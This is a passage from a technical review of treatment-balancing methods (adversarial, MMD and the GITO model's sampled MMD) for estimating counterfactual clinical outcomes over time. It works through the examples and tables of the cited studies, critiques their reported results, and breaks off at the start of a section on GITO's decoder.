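An encoder that drops only some information about severity has a milder form of this problem. Melnychuk, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Representation Learning for Estimating Causal Quantities*, note that balancing groups by reducing a distance between their distributions is sure to converge on the right answer only if the encoder is invertible, meaning that the full record can be reconstructed from the vector. But an invertible encoder cannot fully match groups whose records differ, because reversing the encoding would turn matched vectors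 back into matched records. The quality of the estimate therefore depends on which information the matching discards.

The usual argument for the combined loss is an upper bound on the error in the estimated treatment effects. In *Counterfactual Representation Learning with Balancing Weights* (Assaad, Mehta and colleagues, 2021), this bound is twice the sum of the two groups' prediction errors, plus a multiple of the distance between their representations, plus a constant. Lowering the bound does not necessarily lower the error, however, and Assaad and colleagues warn that results are sensitive to the strength of the balancing.

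### Balancing against a second network

*Estimating Counterfactual Treatment Outcomes over Time Through Adversarially Balanced Representations* (Bica, Jordon and colleagues, 2020) introduced adversarial balancing for treatments that change over time, in a model called the Counterfactual Recurrent Network (CRN). The CRN's encoder passes the representation to two networks. The outcome network uses the representation and the treatment to forecast the next outcome, while the treatment classifier predicts the treatment from the representation alone.

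The classifier minimizes its cross-entropy, $\mathcal L_T=-\log c_T(B)$, where $c_T(B)$ is the probability it gave to the treatment the patient actually received. The encoder minimizes $\mathcal L_Y-\lambda\mathcal L_T$, so it gains when the classifier does worse. One training step goes as follows:

1. The encoder computes a vector for each patient in the batch.
2. The outcome network forecasts the outcome, and the classifier predicts the treatment.
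3. The classifier's weights change to reduce its error.
4. The encoder's weights change to reduce the forecast error and *increase* the classifier's error.

A gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the classifier allows the encoder to be trained to match treatment groups in a single pass. The layer passes the encoder's vector forward unchanged and flips the sign of the gradient on the way back.

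If doctors treat 20% of patients and the vectors carry no information about treatment, the classifier's best option is to give every patient a probability of 0.2, which results in an average loss of 0.50. Any information about treatment would let a well-trained classifier go below 0.50, so the encoder does best when the vectors carry none. Bica and colleagues prove that their adversarial game reaches its optimum only when the representation has the same distribution in every treatment group.

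The proof assumes the best possible classifier for each encoder, but in practice both networks change at once. Melnychuk, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2022), in *Causal Transformer for Estimating Counterfactual Outcomes*, point out two problems. If the classifier learns too quickly, its gradients vanish and the encoder gets no useful signal. If $\lambda$ is too large, the encoder may produce vectors that predict the *opposite* treatment, so reversing the classifier's answer still reveals the treatment.

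The Causal Transformer (CT) keeps the treatment classifier but gives the encoder a different balancing term, called domain confusion. With two treatments it is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{conf}}=-\tfrac12\left[\log c_1(B)+\log c_0(B)\right],$$

which is smallest when the classifier gives each treatment a probability of 0.5. *CAETC* (2026), a model that combines balancing with an autoencoder, instead maximizes the entropy of the classifier's prediction, which also peaks at 0.5. The table shows the encoder's balancing term under each method for one treated patient. Lower is better for the encoder.

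| Classifier's probability that this patient was treated | Gradient reversal | Domain confusion | Negative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.11 | 1.20 | −0.33 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | 1.20 | −0.33 |

Gradient reversal rewards the encoder more for a confidently wrong classifier than for an unsure one. Domain confusion and entropy remove that incentive.

The classifier in CT still minimizes its ordinary cross-entropy. The developer has to stop the gradient of that loss before it reaches the encoder, or the encoder would learn to make treatment easier to predict. *Causal Contrastive Learning for Counterfactual Regression Over Time* (2024) also blocks this gradient, then trains the encoder to lower the mutual information between representation and treatment, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

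Melnychuk, Frauen and Feuerriegel prove that domain confusion also reaches its optimum only when the treatment groups match. The loss at that optimum depends on how common treatment is. If doctors treat 20% of patients, a well-calibrated classifier predicts an average treatment probability of 0.2, and the average confusion loss can't go below 0.92, which it reaches only when the classifier assigns every patient a probability of 0.2. A developer who waits for the loss to fall to 0.69, the value for groups of equal size, would be training towards the wrong target.

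Adversarial training can also oscillate as each network responds to the other. CT reduces the oscillation by keeping a running average of all the networks' weights. In a strongly confounded tumour simulation, removing this averaging raised the normalized one-step RMSE from 1.32 to 1.70. CT also gives its balancing term a small weight of 0.01 and phases it in during training.

As Zhang and colleagues describe ACTIN (Adversarial Counterfactual Temporal Inference Network), its second network, the discriminator, instead learns to tell real pairs of patient vectors and treatments from fake ones. The fake pairs use treatments shuffled among patients or drawn at random. The encoder learns to make the real and fake pairs indistinguishable.

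Suppose the vector shows severity and doctors give a vasopressor mainly to severely ill patients. A "severe" vector paired with "no vasopressor" is then more common among the fakes, which gives them away. Shuffling breaks the link between vector and treatment but leaves the overall distribution of each unchanged. Real and fake pairs can therefore look alike only if

$$P(B,T)=P(B)\,P(T),$$

which is another way of writing treatment balance. With equal numbers of real and fake pairs, the best discriminator then gives every pair a probability of 0.5.

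### Measuring the mismatch directly

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) needs no second network. It uses a kernel, a function that scores how similar two vectors are. GITO uses the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(x,y)=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which equals 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width $\sigma$ determines how quickly it falls.

MMD compares similarity within groups with similarity between them. If treated and untreated patients have the same distribution of vectors, a treated patient is on average as similar to an untreated patient as to another treated one. For $n$ treated vectors $x_i$ and $n$ untreated vectors $y_i$, the unbiased estimator of the squared distance is

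$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}{}^2=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}k(x_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}k(y_i,y_j)-\frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j).$$

Take two treated patients with representations 0 and 1, two untreated patients with representations 2 and 3, and $\sigma=1$.

- Within the treated group, the only distance is 1, and $e^{-1/2}=0.607$.
- Within the untreated group, the distance is also 1, which gives another 0.607.
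- Between the groups, the distances are 2, 3, 1 and 2. Their similarities are 0.135, 0.011, 0.607 and 0.135, which average 0.222.

The estimate is $0.607+0.607-2(0.222)=0.77$. Training lowers it mainly by moving treated and untreated vectors closer together.

The estimate can be negative. If the untreated patients also had representations 0 and 1, it would be −0.39, because the within-group terms leave out each patient's comparison with themselves, while the between-group term includes pairs of identical values. When two groups have the same distribution, the estimates average zero over many random samples, so an occasional negative value in a training log doesn't indicate a bug.

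The estimate depends heavily on the width. With $\sigma=10$, the same four points give an estimate of 0.034, less than a twentieth of the original value, although the groups are just as easy to tell apart. A fixed width also lets the encoder lower the penalty by shrinking all its vectors instead of matching the groups.

### How GITO applies MMD

Before developers applied adversarial balancing to treatments that change over time, they trained encoders to reduce the distance between the representations of treated and untreated patients. *An Empirical Examination of Balancing Strategy for Counterfactual Estimation on Time Series* (2024) gives counterfactual regression, a method from 2017, as an example. Bica and colleagues rejected such distances partly because existing versions compared only two groups. GITO handles more than two by averaging the distance over every pair of treatment groups.

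The main version of GITO is ACTIN with its discriminator replaced by sMMD, and Zhang and colleagues also made the same replacement in CRN and CT. Each training step has five parts:

1. Encode a batch of patients and sort the vectors by treatment.
2. For each pair of treatment groups, draw 200 vectors at random from each group. If either group has fewer than 200, skip the pair.
3. Set the kernel width from the median distance among the 400 vectors.
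4. Compute the unbiased estimate for each pair, add up the results and divide by the total number of pairs.
5. Add $\lambda$ times this average to the prediction error, then update the encoder and the outcome network together.

Sampling keeps the computation manageable. The 3,500 training patients contribute roughly 157,000 patient-hours, and comparing all of them would take about 12 billion kernel evaluations, while comparing two subsets of 200 takes about 80,000.

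The median rule in step 3 is meant to adapt the kernel to the scale of the vectors. If $\sigma^2$ is the median of the *squared* distances, the kernel's width shrinks in proportion to the vectors, so the encoder can't lower the penalty just by shrinking them. But the paper describes $\sigma$ as the square root of the median distance. If that means the ordinary distance, shrinking every vector still lowers the penalty. Making the four points above a hundred times smaller would cut it from 0.79 to 0.02.

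Skipping groups with fewer than 200 vectors could keep the penalty at zero throughout training. The published training loop computes the penalty separately at each hour, and the published batch sizes are 64, 128 and 256. If each item in a batch is a patient, no batch could supply 200 vectors for each of two groups at one hour. The code presumably pools vectors from all hours instead.

Pooling solves that problem but weakens the match. Treated patients might have higher values than untreated patients early in their stay and lower ones later, so the groups match overall but not at any given hour. An adversarial classifier used for all hours can miss the same mismatch. Many of the 200 vectors would also come from the same few patients, so the sample contains less information than 200 vectors from different patients would.

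Even with pooling, the matching can skip rare treatment groups. A batch of 64 patients with 45 hours each has about 2,900 patient-hours. In the cohort, patients receive vasopressors in about 16% of hours and ventilation in 23%. If doctors gave the two independently, only about 110 patient-hours would include both. A model that treated each combination as a group would skip every pair that includes the group receiving both treatments. Step 4 still counts skipped pairs in its average, so they would appear perfectly matched in the training log. The paper defines two treatment categories but models two yes/no treatments, so it is unclear whether GITO uses these combinations.

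To match demographic groups, a developer can replace the treatment label with the group label in any of these losses. A classifier would predict ethnicity instead of treatment, or MMD would compare men with women. But small groups make GITO's settings impractical. A batch of 128 patients would include about three Asian patients, with fewer than 140 hours between them, so the penalty would usually skip that group for falling below the minimum. Lowering the minimum would include the group, but the match would then depend on about three patients in each batch.

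GITO increases $\lambda$ during training so that the encoder can learn to predict before balancing becomes strong. At epoch $e$ (one pass through the training data) out of a maximum of $E$,

$$\lambda_e=\frac{2}{1+\exp(-10e/E)}-1.$$

The formula rises fastest at the start, reaching 0.46 after a tenth of the epochs, 0.91 after three tenths and 0.99 at the halfway point. Zhang and colleagues instead describe a gradual rise that reaches full strength in the middle to late part of training.

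### Does sampling make the constraint softer?

Zhang and colleagues align small random subsets, and they state that the average of the estimator over these subsets equals the squared MMD between the full distributions. Sampling makes individual training steps noisier, but on average they push the encoder in the same direction, and just as hard, as the full MMD would. The mathematics therefore doesn't support their argument that aligning subsets is gentler than global balancing and lets the encoder keep more of what distinguishes one patient from another.

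They also note that the Gaussian kernel gives an MMD of zero only when two distributions are identical. The target is therefore complete matching, as it is for CRN, CT and ACTIN. The average is exact only for a fixed kernel, and GITO recomputes the kernel's width at each step, but the target stays the same because every positive width gives zero only for identical distributions. Adversarial methods also train on random batches, so sampling is not unique to sMMD.

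The team's ablation makes it less likely that sampling matters. They tried subsets of 50, 100, 200 and 500 vectors, and RMSE changed by less than 0.5%. If small subsets preserved individual detail, forecasts should have got worse as the subsets grew. The test isn't conclusive, because RMSE doesn't measure how well the groups matched or how much clinical information remained.

If sMMD is gentler in practice, something else must explain it. The most obvious candidate is $\lambda$. Suppose treated and untreated patients differ by one unit on a measurement that helps the forecast, and the encoder keeps a gap of $g$ units. Let the lost accuracy cost $(1-g)^2$ and the mismatch cost $\lambda g^2$. The total is smallest at

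$$g=\frac{1}{1+\lambda},$$

so the encoder keeps half the gap when $\lambda=1$ and a tenth when $\lambda=9$. The mismatch cost on its own is zero only at $g=0$, but at any finite weight the encoder stops short of that.

We can't tell from the weights in the paper which method matches treatment groups more strongly, because the weights multiply different quantities. ACTIN's weight is 0.01, and sMMD's rises to nearly 1. The strength of matching also depends on the weight schedule, since a model that stops training early may never reach the full weight.

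The kernel may also matter, because a Gaussian kernel is nearly insensitive to differences much smaller than its width, while a discriminator can learn to use them. The squared MMD also cannot exceed 2, whereas gradient reversal trains the encoder to increase the classifier's loss, which has no upper limit. Training with sMMD may be steadier too, because the encoder doesn't have to adapt to a second network that keeps changing. Skipped pairs would also weaken the constraint, but only by leaving some groups unmatched.

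Zhang and colleagues found that a decoder could reconstruct patients' variables more accurately from sMMD representations than from adversarial ones. That could mean sMMD matches the groups equally well while losing less information, or that it matches them less closely. To find out which, a developer would have to compare the methods at settings that leave the same amount of treatment information in the representations.

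Assaad and colleagues propose loosening the constraint by weighting patients so that the treatment groups match before the encoder changes anything. They first estimate each patient's probability of treatment, $e(x)$. Under the weighting they recommend, a treated patient counts as $1-e(x)$ and an untreated patient as $e(x)$. Among 100 severely ill patients with a 90% chance of treatment, about 90 get the drug and count as 0.1 each, while the other 10 count as 0.9 each, so both groups have a total weight of about 9. The encoder can keep severity in the vector because severity no longer distinguishes the weighted groups.

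This method works only as well as the estimate of $e(x)$, and it shifts training toward patients whom doctors might reasonably treat either way. Assaad and colleagues developed it for a single treatment decision, so using it for hourly decisions would require further work.

### What sMMD saves in training

| | ACTIN | ACTIN with sMMD |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 120,000 | 116,100 |
| Time per epoch | 5.12 s | 4.04 s |
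| Total training time | 23.44 min | 21.34 min |
| Time per prediction | 34.67 ms | 32.81 ms |

Removing the discriminator made each epoch 21% faster but cut total training time by only 9%, because training with sMMD took more epochs. Dividing total time by time per epoch gives about 317 epochs with sMMD and 275 with the discriminator. These figures contradict the caption to the published table, which says that sMMD slows each epoch slightly and saves time by converging faster.

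The savings are small for a model that trains in under half an hour. The greater practical benefit is probably simpler training, with one loss to minimize and no second network to tune. We can't infer much about balancing from the difference in prediction time, because a deployed model doesn't need the discriminator to make a forecast.

### What a builder should record

Two models described as "balanced with MMD" can differ enough to give different results. A builder should record at least the following:

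- The exact groups, including how the model handles combinations of treatments, and whether matching happens at each hour or across all hours.
- The balancing loss and which networks each part of it updates. For adversarial methods, this includes the second network's size, learning rate and number of updates per encoder update.
- The final $\lambda$, its schedule, and its value at the epoch that produced the saved model. GITO keeps the version with the best validation result and stops after 10 epochs without improvement in forecast error. With a maximum of 400 epochs, a model saved at epoch 20 would have trained with a $\lambda$ of no more than 0.24.
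- The kernel, the formula for its width, and whether the width changes during training. If it does, values of the penalty from different epochs aren't directly comparable.
- The batch size in patients and in patient-hours, the subset size, and how often each pair of groups was skipped.
- The mismatch that remains in the saved model, measured on held-out patients with a fixed kernel. A developer who selects models on forecast error alone may choose one that predicts well because it is barely balanced.

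## Measuring what balancing costs in accuracy

Over-balancing means matching the treatment groups so closely that the encoder loses information the forecast needs. A developer can watch the groups converge in the training log, but the loss of information is harder to see.

Suppose half of all patients are severely ill. Doctors treat most of them, so 80% of treated patients are severely ill, compared with 20% of untreated patients. The outcome is a harm score, where 0 means no change and negative numbers mean improvement. Without treatment, severely ill patients score 10 and mildly ill patients score 0. Treatment lowers every score by 3.

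An encoder that gives every patient the same vector balances the groups perfectly. The outcome network can then learn only one average per treatment:

- Treated patients average $0.8\times 7+0.2\times(-3)=5$.
- Untreated patients average $0.2\times 10+0.8\times 0=2$.

The model estimates that treatment raises harm by 3, but it actually lowers harm by 3. The model also forecasts the same score of 2 for every patient without treatment, although half of them would score 10 and the other half 0.

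Much of this would not be visible in hospital data. The forecasts have an RMSE of 4.0 for the treatments patients received and 7.2 for those they didn't, and the second figure can only be measured in a simulation.

An encoder doesn't have to discard everything to do harm. Suppose its vector is a single label, "severe" or "mild", and the label is equally likely to be right in treated and untreated patients with the same severity:

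| Labels that are correct | "Severe" labels among treated / untreated patients | Estimated effect among patients with the same label |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% / 20% | −3.0 |
| 99% | 79% / 21% | −2.6 |
| 90% | 74% / 26% | −0.2 |
| 75% | 65% / 35% | +1.9 |
| 50% | 50% / 50% | +3.0 |

When 90% of labels are correct, the groups are still far from balanced, yet the drug already looks almost useless. Among patients labelled "severe", 97% of the treated are severely ill, compared with only 69% of the untreated. Comparing patients with the same label therefore still means comparing treated patients with untreated patients who are healthier on average.

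### Confounding that the encoder creates

Melnychuk, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Bounds on Representation-Induced Confounding Bias for Treatment Effect Estimation*, give this error a name and a definition. For patients with representation $b$, representation-induced confounding bias is the true average effect minus the difference the model sees:

$$E[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid B=b]-\big(E[Y\mid T=1,B=b]-E[Y\mid T=0,B=b]\big).$$

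For the constant vector, this is $-3-(+3)=-6$. Unmeasured confounding has the same effect on an estimate, but here the hospital recorded severity and the encoder discarded it.

Melnychuk and colleagues distinguish this bias from loss of heterogeneity, where the effect among patients with the same representation differs from the effect given their full records. If treatment lowered harm by 6 in severely ill patients and did nothing for the others, the average effect among patients all represented by the same constant vector would still be −3, which is correct for the group but doesn't match the effect for any patient in it. Melnychuk and colleagues consider the confounding bias more serious, because a correct subgroup average is still useful for many decisions.

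The full record is still available after training, so a developer can estimate how large the bias might be. Their method has four steps:

1. Train the treatment model as usual.
2. Estimate each patient's probability of treatment twice, once from the full record and once from the representation alone. Among patients with nearly the same representation, find the largest ratio between the two sets of odds, $\Gamma$.
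3. Estimate the distribution of outcomes for each treatment at that representation.
4. Reweight those outcomes as far as $\Gamma$ allows in each direction, which gives a lower and an upper bound on the effect.

In the example, the constant vector gives everyone a 50% chance of treatment, or odds of 1. The full record gives odds of 4 for severely ill patients and 1/4 for the others, so $\Gamma=4$. Each patient's correct weight could then be anywhere between $0.5/0.8=0.625$ and $0.5/0.2=2.5$. Putting the largest weights on the lowest scores among treated patients gives an average of 2, and putting them on the highest scores among untreated patients gives 5, so the lower bound is −3. The opposite weighting gives an upper bound of $5.75-1.25=4.5$. A doctor who saw only the estimate of +3 would withhold a useful drug, but the range from −3 to 4.5 would show that the model can't determine whether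 the drug helps or harms.

The team tested the bounds by counting wrong treatment decisions in data with known effects. On a synthetic dataset, decisions based on an unbalanced network with a one-number representation were wrong for 30.8% of patients. Deferring the decision whenever the range between the bounds included zero cut the error rate among the remaining patients by 12.9 percentage points. Part of any such gain comes from setting aside hard cases. The bounds also failed in some cases, such as one strongly balanced model on a small dataset, where the error rate among the remaining patients rose by 6.4 percentage points.

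The range can also be too wide, because it grows when the encoder discards information that predicts treatment but has no bearing on the outcome. The method covers only a single yes/no treatment decision, so a developer would have to extend it before applying it to hourly decisions like GITO's.

### When balancing improves accuracy

Balancing can reduce variance when data are scarce. Melnychuk and colleagues credit this argument for balancing to earlier work by Johansson, Shalit and colleagues. Suppose only four untreated patients have very low blood pressure, and outcomes vary with a standard deviation of 10. Their average outcome has a standard error of 5. If the encoder merges them with 96 untreated patients whose expected outcome differs by 1, the standard error falls to 1 and the merger adds a bias of about 1, so the estimate becomes more accurate overall. But if the expected outcomes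 differ by 20, the bias is about 19 and the estimate becomes less accurate.

In their 2026 paper on orthogonal representation learning, Melnychuk and colleagues turn this into a general condition. The prediction loss stretches the representation where outcomes vary a lot, which makes them easier to fit. The balancing loss shrinks it where treated and untreated patients have little overlap. The two losses are compatible only if outcomes or treatment effects also vary little where there is little overlap.

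A variable that influences treatment but not the outcome, such as one doctor's habit of starting vasopressors early, meets the condition, and an encoder can drop it safely. Severity probably doesn't meet it, because the sickest patients in intensive care have few untreated counterparts and their outcomes depend heavily on how sick they are.

The 2023 experiments fit this account. The table gives the percentage of wrong treatment decisions for the largest representation tested on each dataset. IHDP is a small benchmark based on an infant health programme, and HC-MNIST combines images of handwritten digits with simulated treatments and outcomes. According to the 2026 paper, IHDP is the only one of the three datasets that can be assumed to meet the condition.

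| Model | Synthetic | HC-MNIST | IHDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 9.8 | 11.0 | 2.9 |
| MMD, weight 0.1 | 11.9 | 11.7 | 2.0 |
| MMD, weight 0.5 | 17.9 | 12.9 | 2.2 |
| Wasserstein distance, weight 1 | 10.9 | 31.2 | 1.8 |
| Wasserstein distance, weight 2 | 13.2 | 31.8 | 2.1 |
| No balancing, with a reconstruction loss | 5.6 | 11.6 | 2.8 |
| Wasserstein distance, weight 1, with patient weights | 7.4 | 32.5 | 4.1 |

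(The Wasserstein distance measures how far one distribution would have to move to become the other. Its weights are not comparable with those for MMD.)

Balancing without patient weights reduced errors at every setting on IHDP but increased them at every setting on the other two datasets, so a developer who tested only on IHDP would conclude that balancing improves accuracy. On HC-MNIST, the weakest MMD penalty increased errors by less than one point.

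### Correcting the estimate instead of the representation

Melnychuk and colleagues conclude that balancing can't generally replace orthogonal estimators. These methods are built so that small errors in the estimated treatment probabilities and outcomes have only a second-order effect on the final estimate. One of them, the doubly robust learner, computes an adjusted effect for each patient:

$$\psi=\mu_1-\mu_0+\frac{T-e(x)}{e(x)\,(1-e(x))}\,(Y-\mu_T),$$

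where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the forecasts with and without treatment, $\mu_T$ is the forecast for the treatment the patient received, and $e(x)$ is the probability of treatment given the full record. A second model then learns to predict $\psi$ from the representation.

The constant vector gives forecasts of 5 and 2, so the formula starts from the wrong effect of +3. The adjusted value is 5.5 for severely ill treated patients and mildly ill untreated patients, who make up 80% of all patients, and −37 for the remaining 20%. The average is $0.8\times5.5+0.2\times(-37)=-3$, which is the correct effect.

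The correction requires accurate treatment probabilities because the outcome forecasts here are badly wrong. It also depends on a few patients with very large values, so estimates become unstable where one treatment is rare. It restores only the average effect, and a doctor still can't use the constant vector to identify which patients are severely ill.

To test this, the team added orthogonal second stages to ten kinds of balanced network. Across 77 semi-synthetic datasets, each with 4,802 records and 82 variables, the second stage reduced error in 60.3% to 80.5% of runs, depending on the network and the estimator. These percentages don't show how large the improvements were. They also don't isolate the harm from balancing, because the same estimators improved an unbalanced network's treatment effect estimates in 67% to 69% of runs. The evidence therefore supports adding an orthogonal stage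 more strongly than removing the balancing penalty.

### What other remedies give up

An invertible encoder avoids representation-induced bias because it loses no information, but it also gives up the benefit of compression. In the table above, adding a reconstruction loss cut errors from 9.8% to 5.6% on the synthetic data, where the encoder mapped two variables to two numbers. It didn't help on HC-MNIST, where the encoder compressed 785 variables into 78 numbers.

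*CAETC* requires only partial invertibility. A decoder must be able to recover the current treatment, outcome and time-varying measurements from the representation, but it need not recover the older history, because forcing a network to retain many past steps can hurt its forecasts. The representation could therefore lose an earlier drop in blood pressure that still influences the doctor's decision. Keeping the current treatment recoverable may also conflict with the balancing loss, which removes information that predicts the next treatment, because a patient on a vasopressor now will often still be on it an hour later.

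Another approach, Mamba-CDSP, removes correlation between a patient's history and the planned treatment. *CAETC* describes it as matching only the averages of the treatment groups. This leaves more information in the representation, but it can miss large differences. For example, if half the treated patients have a value of 0 and half have 10, while every untreated patient has 5, both groups average 5.

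Assaad and colleagues proposed weighting patients before matching them, which should let the encoder keep severity. Their method did better than unweighted matching on the synthetic data but worse on IHDP. On HC-MNIST, its error rate ranged from 13.6% with a 7-number representation to 32.5% with a 78-number one, so a developer can't assume that weighting makes strong balancing safe.

The simplest remedy is a small balancing weight, but this no longer guarantees that the groups match, and the developer still has to choose the weight. Error on recorded outcomes is a poor basis for that choice, as the RMSEs of 4.0 and 7.2 in the severity example illustrate. Melnychuk and colleagues note that, in general, developers cannot choose between treatment-effect models from observational data alone without relying on further estimates.

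### Balanced and unbalanced models of treatment over time

The results so far concern one treatment decision per patient. For repeated decisions, *An Empirical Examination of Balancing Strategy for Counterfactual Estimation on Time Series* compares CRN and the Causal Transformer with versions trained on prediction error alone. The researchers used the same kind of tumour simulator as GITO, with five runs per setting and forecasts up to five steps ahead.

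At confounding strengths of 1 and 3, balanced and unbalanced models performed similarly. At a strength of 10, the unbalanced models were better in most cases, and the balanced models' results varied much more between runs. Balancing didn't improve accuracy on semi-synthetic data built from MIMIC-III records either. Three older approaches that reweight patients or simulate their trajectories did poorly under weak confounding but were more accurate and more stable at a strength of 10. Adjusting for strong confounding may therefore still be necessary, but not with this kind of balancing.

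*Controllable Sequence Editing for Biological and Clinical Trajectories* (2025) provides similar evidence. It extends CRN and the Causal Transformer with CLEF, a module that learns "temporal concepts" from a patient's trajectory. On simulated tumours and intensive care data, the CLEF versions with no balancing loss performed best among the CRN and Causal Transformer models. The researchers suggest that the temporal concepts are already balanced. If so, the encoder reached balance without a penalty, and the result is weak evidence about encoders that don't.

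*CAETC* keeps adversarial balancing and reports large improvements over existing methods. But it also adds a decoder and changes how the treatment enters the forecast, so comparing it with CRN or the Causal Transformer can't show whether balancing caused the gain.

Matching the treatment groups doesn't guarantee a correct effect estimate, which makes these results less surprising. *DeepBlip* (2025), which introduces another method for estimating treatment effects over time, describes CRN's handling of confounding as heuristic.

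### How much of GITO's gain comes from sMMD

GITO's simulation includes the comparison that matters most, but only at a confounding strength of 10. Zhang and colleagues trained ACTIN with its usual adversary, with no balancing, and with sMMD. The table gives the RMSE over ten runs:

| Steps ahead | Adversarial balancing | No balancing | sMMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.57 | 4.52 | 4.38 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 1.94 | 1.94 |
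| 3 | 4.11 | 2.58 | 2.59 |
| 4 | 4.56 | 3.08 | 3.10 |
| 5 | 4.71 | 3.53 | 3.51 |
| 6 | 4.61 | 3.92 | 3.87 |
| Average | 4.15 | 3.26 | 3.23 |

Replacing the adversary with sMMD lowered the average error by 0.92, but removing the adversary alone lowered it by 0.89. About 97% of the gain therefore came from dropping adversarial balancing. The remaining 0.03 is much smaller than the standard deviation across runs, which was about 0.9 for both models. If both used the same random seeds, a paired comparison might detect a small difference, but the paper doesn't report one.

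Most of that 0.03 comes from the one-step forecasts. From two to six steps ahead, the average RMSE was 3.01 without balancing and 3.00 with sMMD.

Adversarial balancing was by far the most accurate method for predicting one step ahead. The other two models did far worse at one step than at two, which is odd. The one-step and multi-step tests may use different sets of simulated treatments, which would make a single average across all six steps hard to interpret.

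Zhang and colleagues conclude that sMMD corrects treatment bias without an accuracy penalty. Their simulation gives good evidence that there is no penalty, but not that sMMD corrects the bias. The simulator supplies outcomes under treatments the patient didn't receive, so any reduction in confounding bias should have lowered the RMSE. The adversarial result also comes from a narrow test, because the published search ranges list only one balancing weight for ACTIN, 0.01. A different weight might have done better.

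At confounding strengths from 0 to 7, the published results compare sMMD only with adversarial balancing. One step ahead, the RMSEs were:

| Confounding strength | CRN / with sMMD | Causal Transformer / with sMMD | ACTIN / with sMMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 / 0.81 | 0.76 / 0.76 | 0.75 / 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.82 / 0.85 | 0.78 / 0.78 | 0.78 / 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.89 / 0.91 | 0.88 / 0.87 | 0.85 / 0.85 |
| 3 | 1.13 / 1.15 | 1.15 / 1.16 | 1.01 / 1.02 |
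| 4 | 1.33 / 1.48 | 1.62 / 1.58 | 1.29 / 1.26 |
| 5 | 1.88 / 1.86 | 2.06 / 1.95 | 1.56 / 1.51 |
| 6 | 2.43 / 2.46 | 2.46 / 2.39 | 2.03 / 1.86 |
| 7 | 3.06 / 3.14 | 3.07 / 3.12 | 2.76 / 2.74 |

With ACTIN, sMMD made little difference up to a strength of 3 and reduced error by at most 8% at higher strengths. With CRN, it made the forecasts slightly worse at seven of the eight strengths.

The gains were larger further ahead. At a strength of 5, sMMD lowered ACTIN's error by 14.1% two steps ahead, 16.7% four steps ahead and 13.5% six steps ahead. At a strength of 7, the reductions were 18.2%, 10.5% and 4.8%. Without an unbalanced model for comparison, we can't tell how much of this came from sMMD and how much from removing the adversary. The results at a strength of 10 make removing the adversary the more likely explanation.

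The hospital results have the same gap. Zhang and colleagues report that sMMD reduced error by 2.7% to 11.5% relative to "unbalanced" baselines when models trained on Boston patients made forecasts for patients in Amsterdam. But those baselines, CRN, the Causal Transformer and ACTIN, all use adversarial balancing. sMMD made no real difference to ACTIN's error on patients from the same Boston population. The RMSE was 4.57 mmHg for both versions one hour ahead, and 5.21 against 5.22 mmHg six hours ahead.

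### The comparison to ask for

Anyone judging a balanced model should ask for the same encoder trained with $\lambda=0$ and with several other weights, such as 0.01, 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 3. Every version should use the same data splits, random seeds and tuning budget. A developer using GITO's schedule can multiply the whole schedule by each weight, and should save the models only after $\lambda$ levels off.

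For each weight, the developer should report the forecast error and how well a newly trained classifier can predict treatment from the frozen representation. In a simulation, the forecast error should cover the treatments patients didn't receive. The two measurements together help to explain what the penalty is doing:

| What happens as $\lambda$ rises from zero | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Treatment becomes harder to predict, and error falls before rising again | Balancing helps up to a point, then over-balancing sets in |
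| Treatment becomes harder to predict, and error stays flat | The encoder is dropping information the forecast didn't need, but balancing isn't improving accuracy |
| Treatment becomes harder to predict, and error rises from the start | The encoder is losing confounders or other predictors of the outcome |
| Neither changes | The penalty is too weak, or training is skipping the groups it should match |

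ACTIN and its sMMD version become the same model at $\lambda=0$ if their encoders and outcome networks match. A developer can therefore plot a curve for each from the same starting point, with the remaining treatment information on one axis and the error on the other. If sMMD preserves more of the information that helps predict outcomes, its error should be lower at the same level of treatment information.

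On hospital data, the curves show only whether balancing hurts forecasts for the treatments patients received. To choose $\lambda$ for treatment decisions, the developer also needs a simulation in which the sickest patients rarely go untreated and their outcomes vary widely, because balancing is most likely to fail under those conditions.

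## Testing what clinical information survives with a reconstruction decoder

Forecast error can show that balancing has reduced accuracy, but not which variables the encoder dropped. To find out, developers train another network, a reconstruction decoder, to recover the patient's original measurements from the representation. If the decoder can estimate a new patient's heart rate to within a few beats per minute, the representation must contain that heart rate in some form.

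The procedure has six steps:

1. Train the treatment model, then freeze the encoder so that later steps can't change it.
2. Split the data by patient, so that every hour of a patient's stay goes into the same set (training, validation or test).
3. Train the decoder on the training patients to predict every variable from the representation, and use the validation patients to decide when to stop.
4. On the test patients, compute the mean squared error (MSE) for each variable separately.
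5. Compare that error with the error of a mean-only prediction, which gives every patient the average value.
6. Repeat the whole procedure with an encoder trained without balancing.

R-squared combines steps 4 and 5. For variable $j$,

$$R_j^2=1-\frac{\text{MSE}_j}{\text{variance}_j},$$

so 0 means the decoder did no better than the mean-only prediction, and 1 means it recovered the variable perfectly. Delta R-squared, or $\Delta R^2$, is the unbalanced encoder's $R^2$ minus the balanced encoder's. A positive value means that the variable was harder to recover after balancing.

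Splitting by patient matters because a patient's measurements change little from one hour to the next, and sex and ethnicity don't change at all. If hours from one stay appeared in both training and test data, the decoder could match a test vector to a training patient and output the sex it had memorized for that patient. In robotics, *Motion-guided Contrastive Regularization For Latent World Models* (2026) similarly keeps all clips from one recorded episode in the same subset when training decoders on frozen encoders.

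The unbalanced encoder has to match the balanced one in everything except the balancing loss, including the size of its vectors. *ReMem* (2025), a paper on image models, compares decoder results only between models with vectors of the same size, to keep the comparison fair. *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (2026) trained networks only to name the biological family of a plant or animal in a photograph, and found that a wider representation raised a new classifier's accuracy at naming the species by 11 percentage points.

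### How GITO's decoder works

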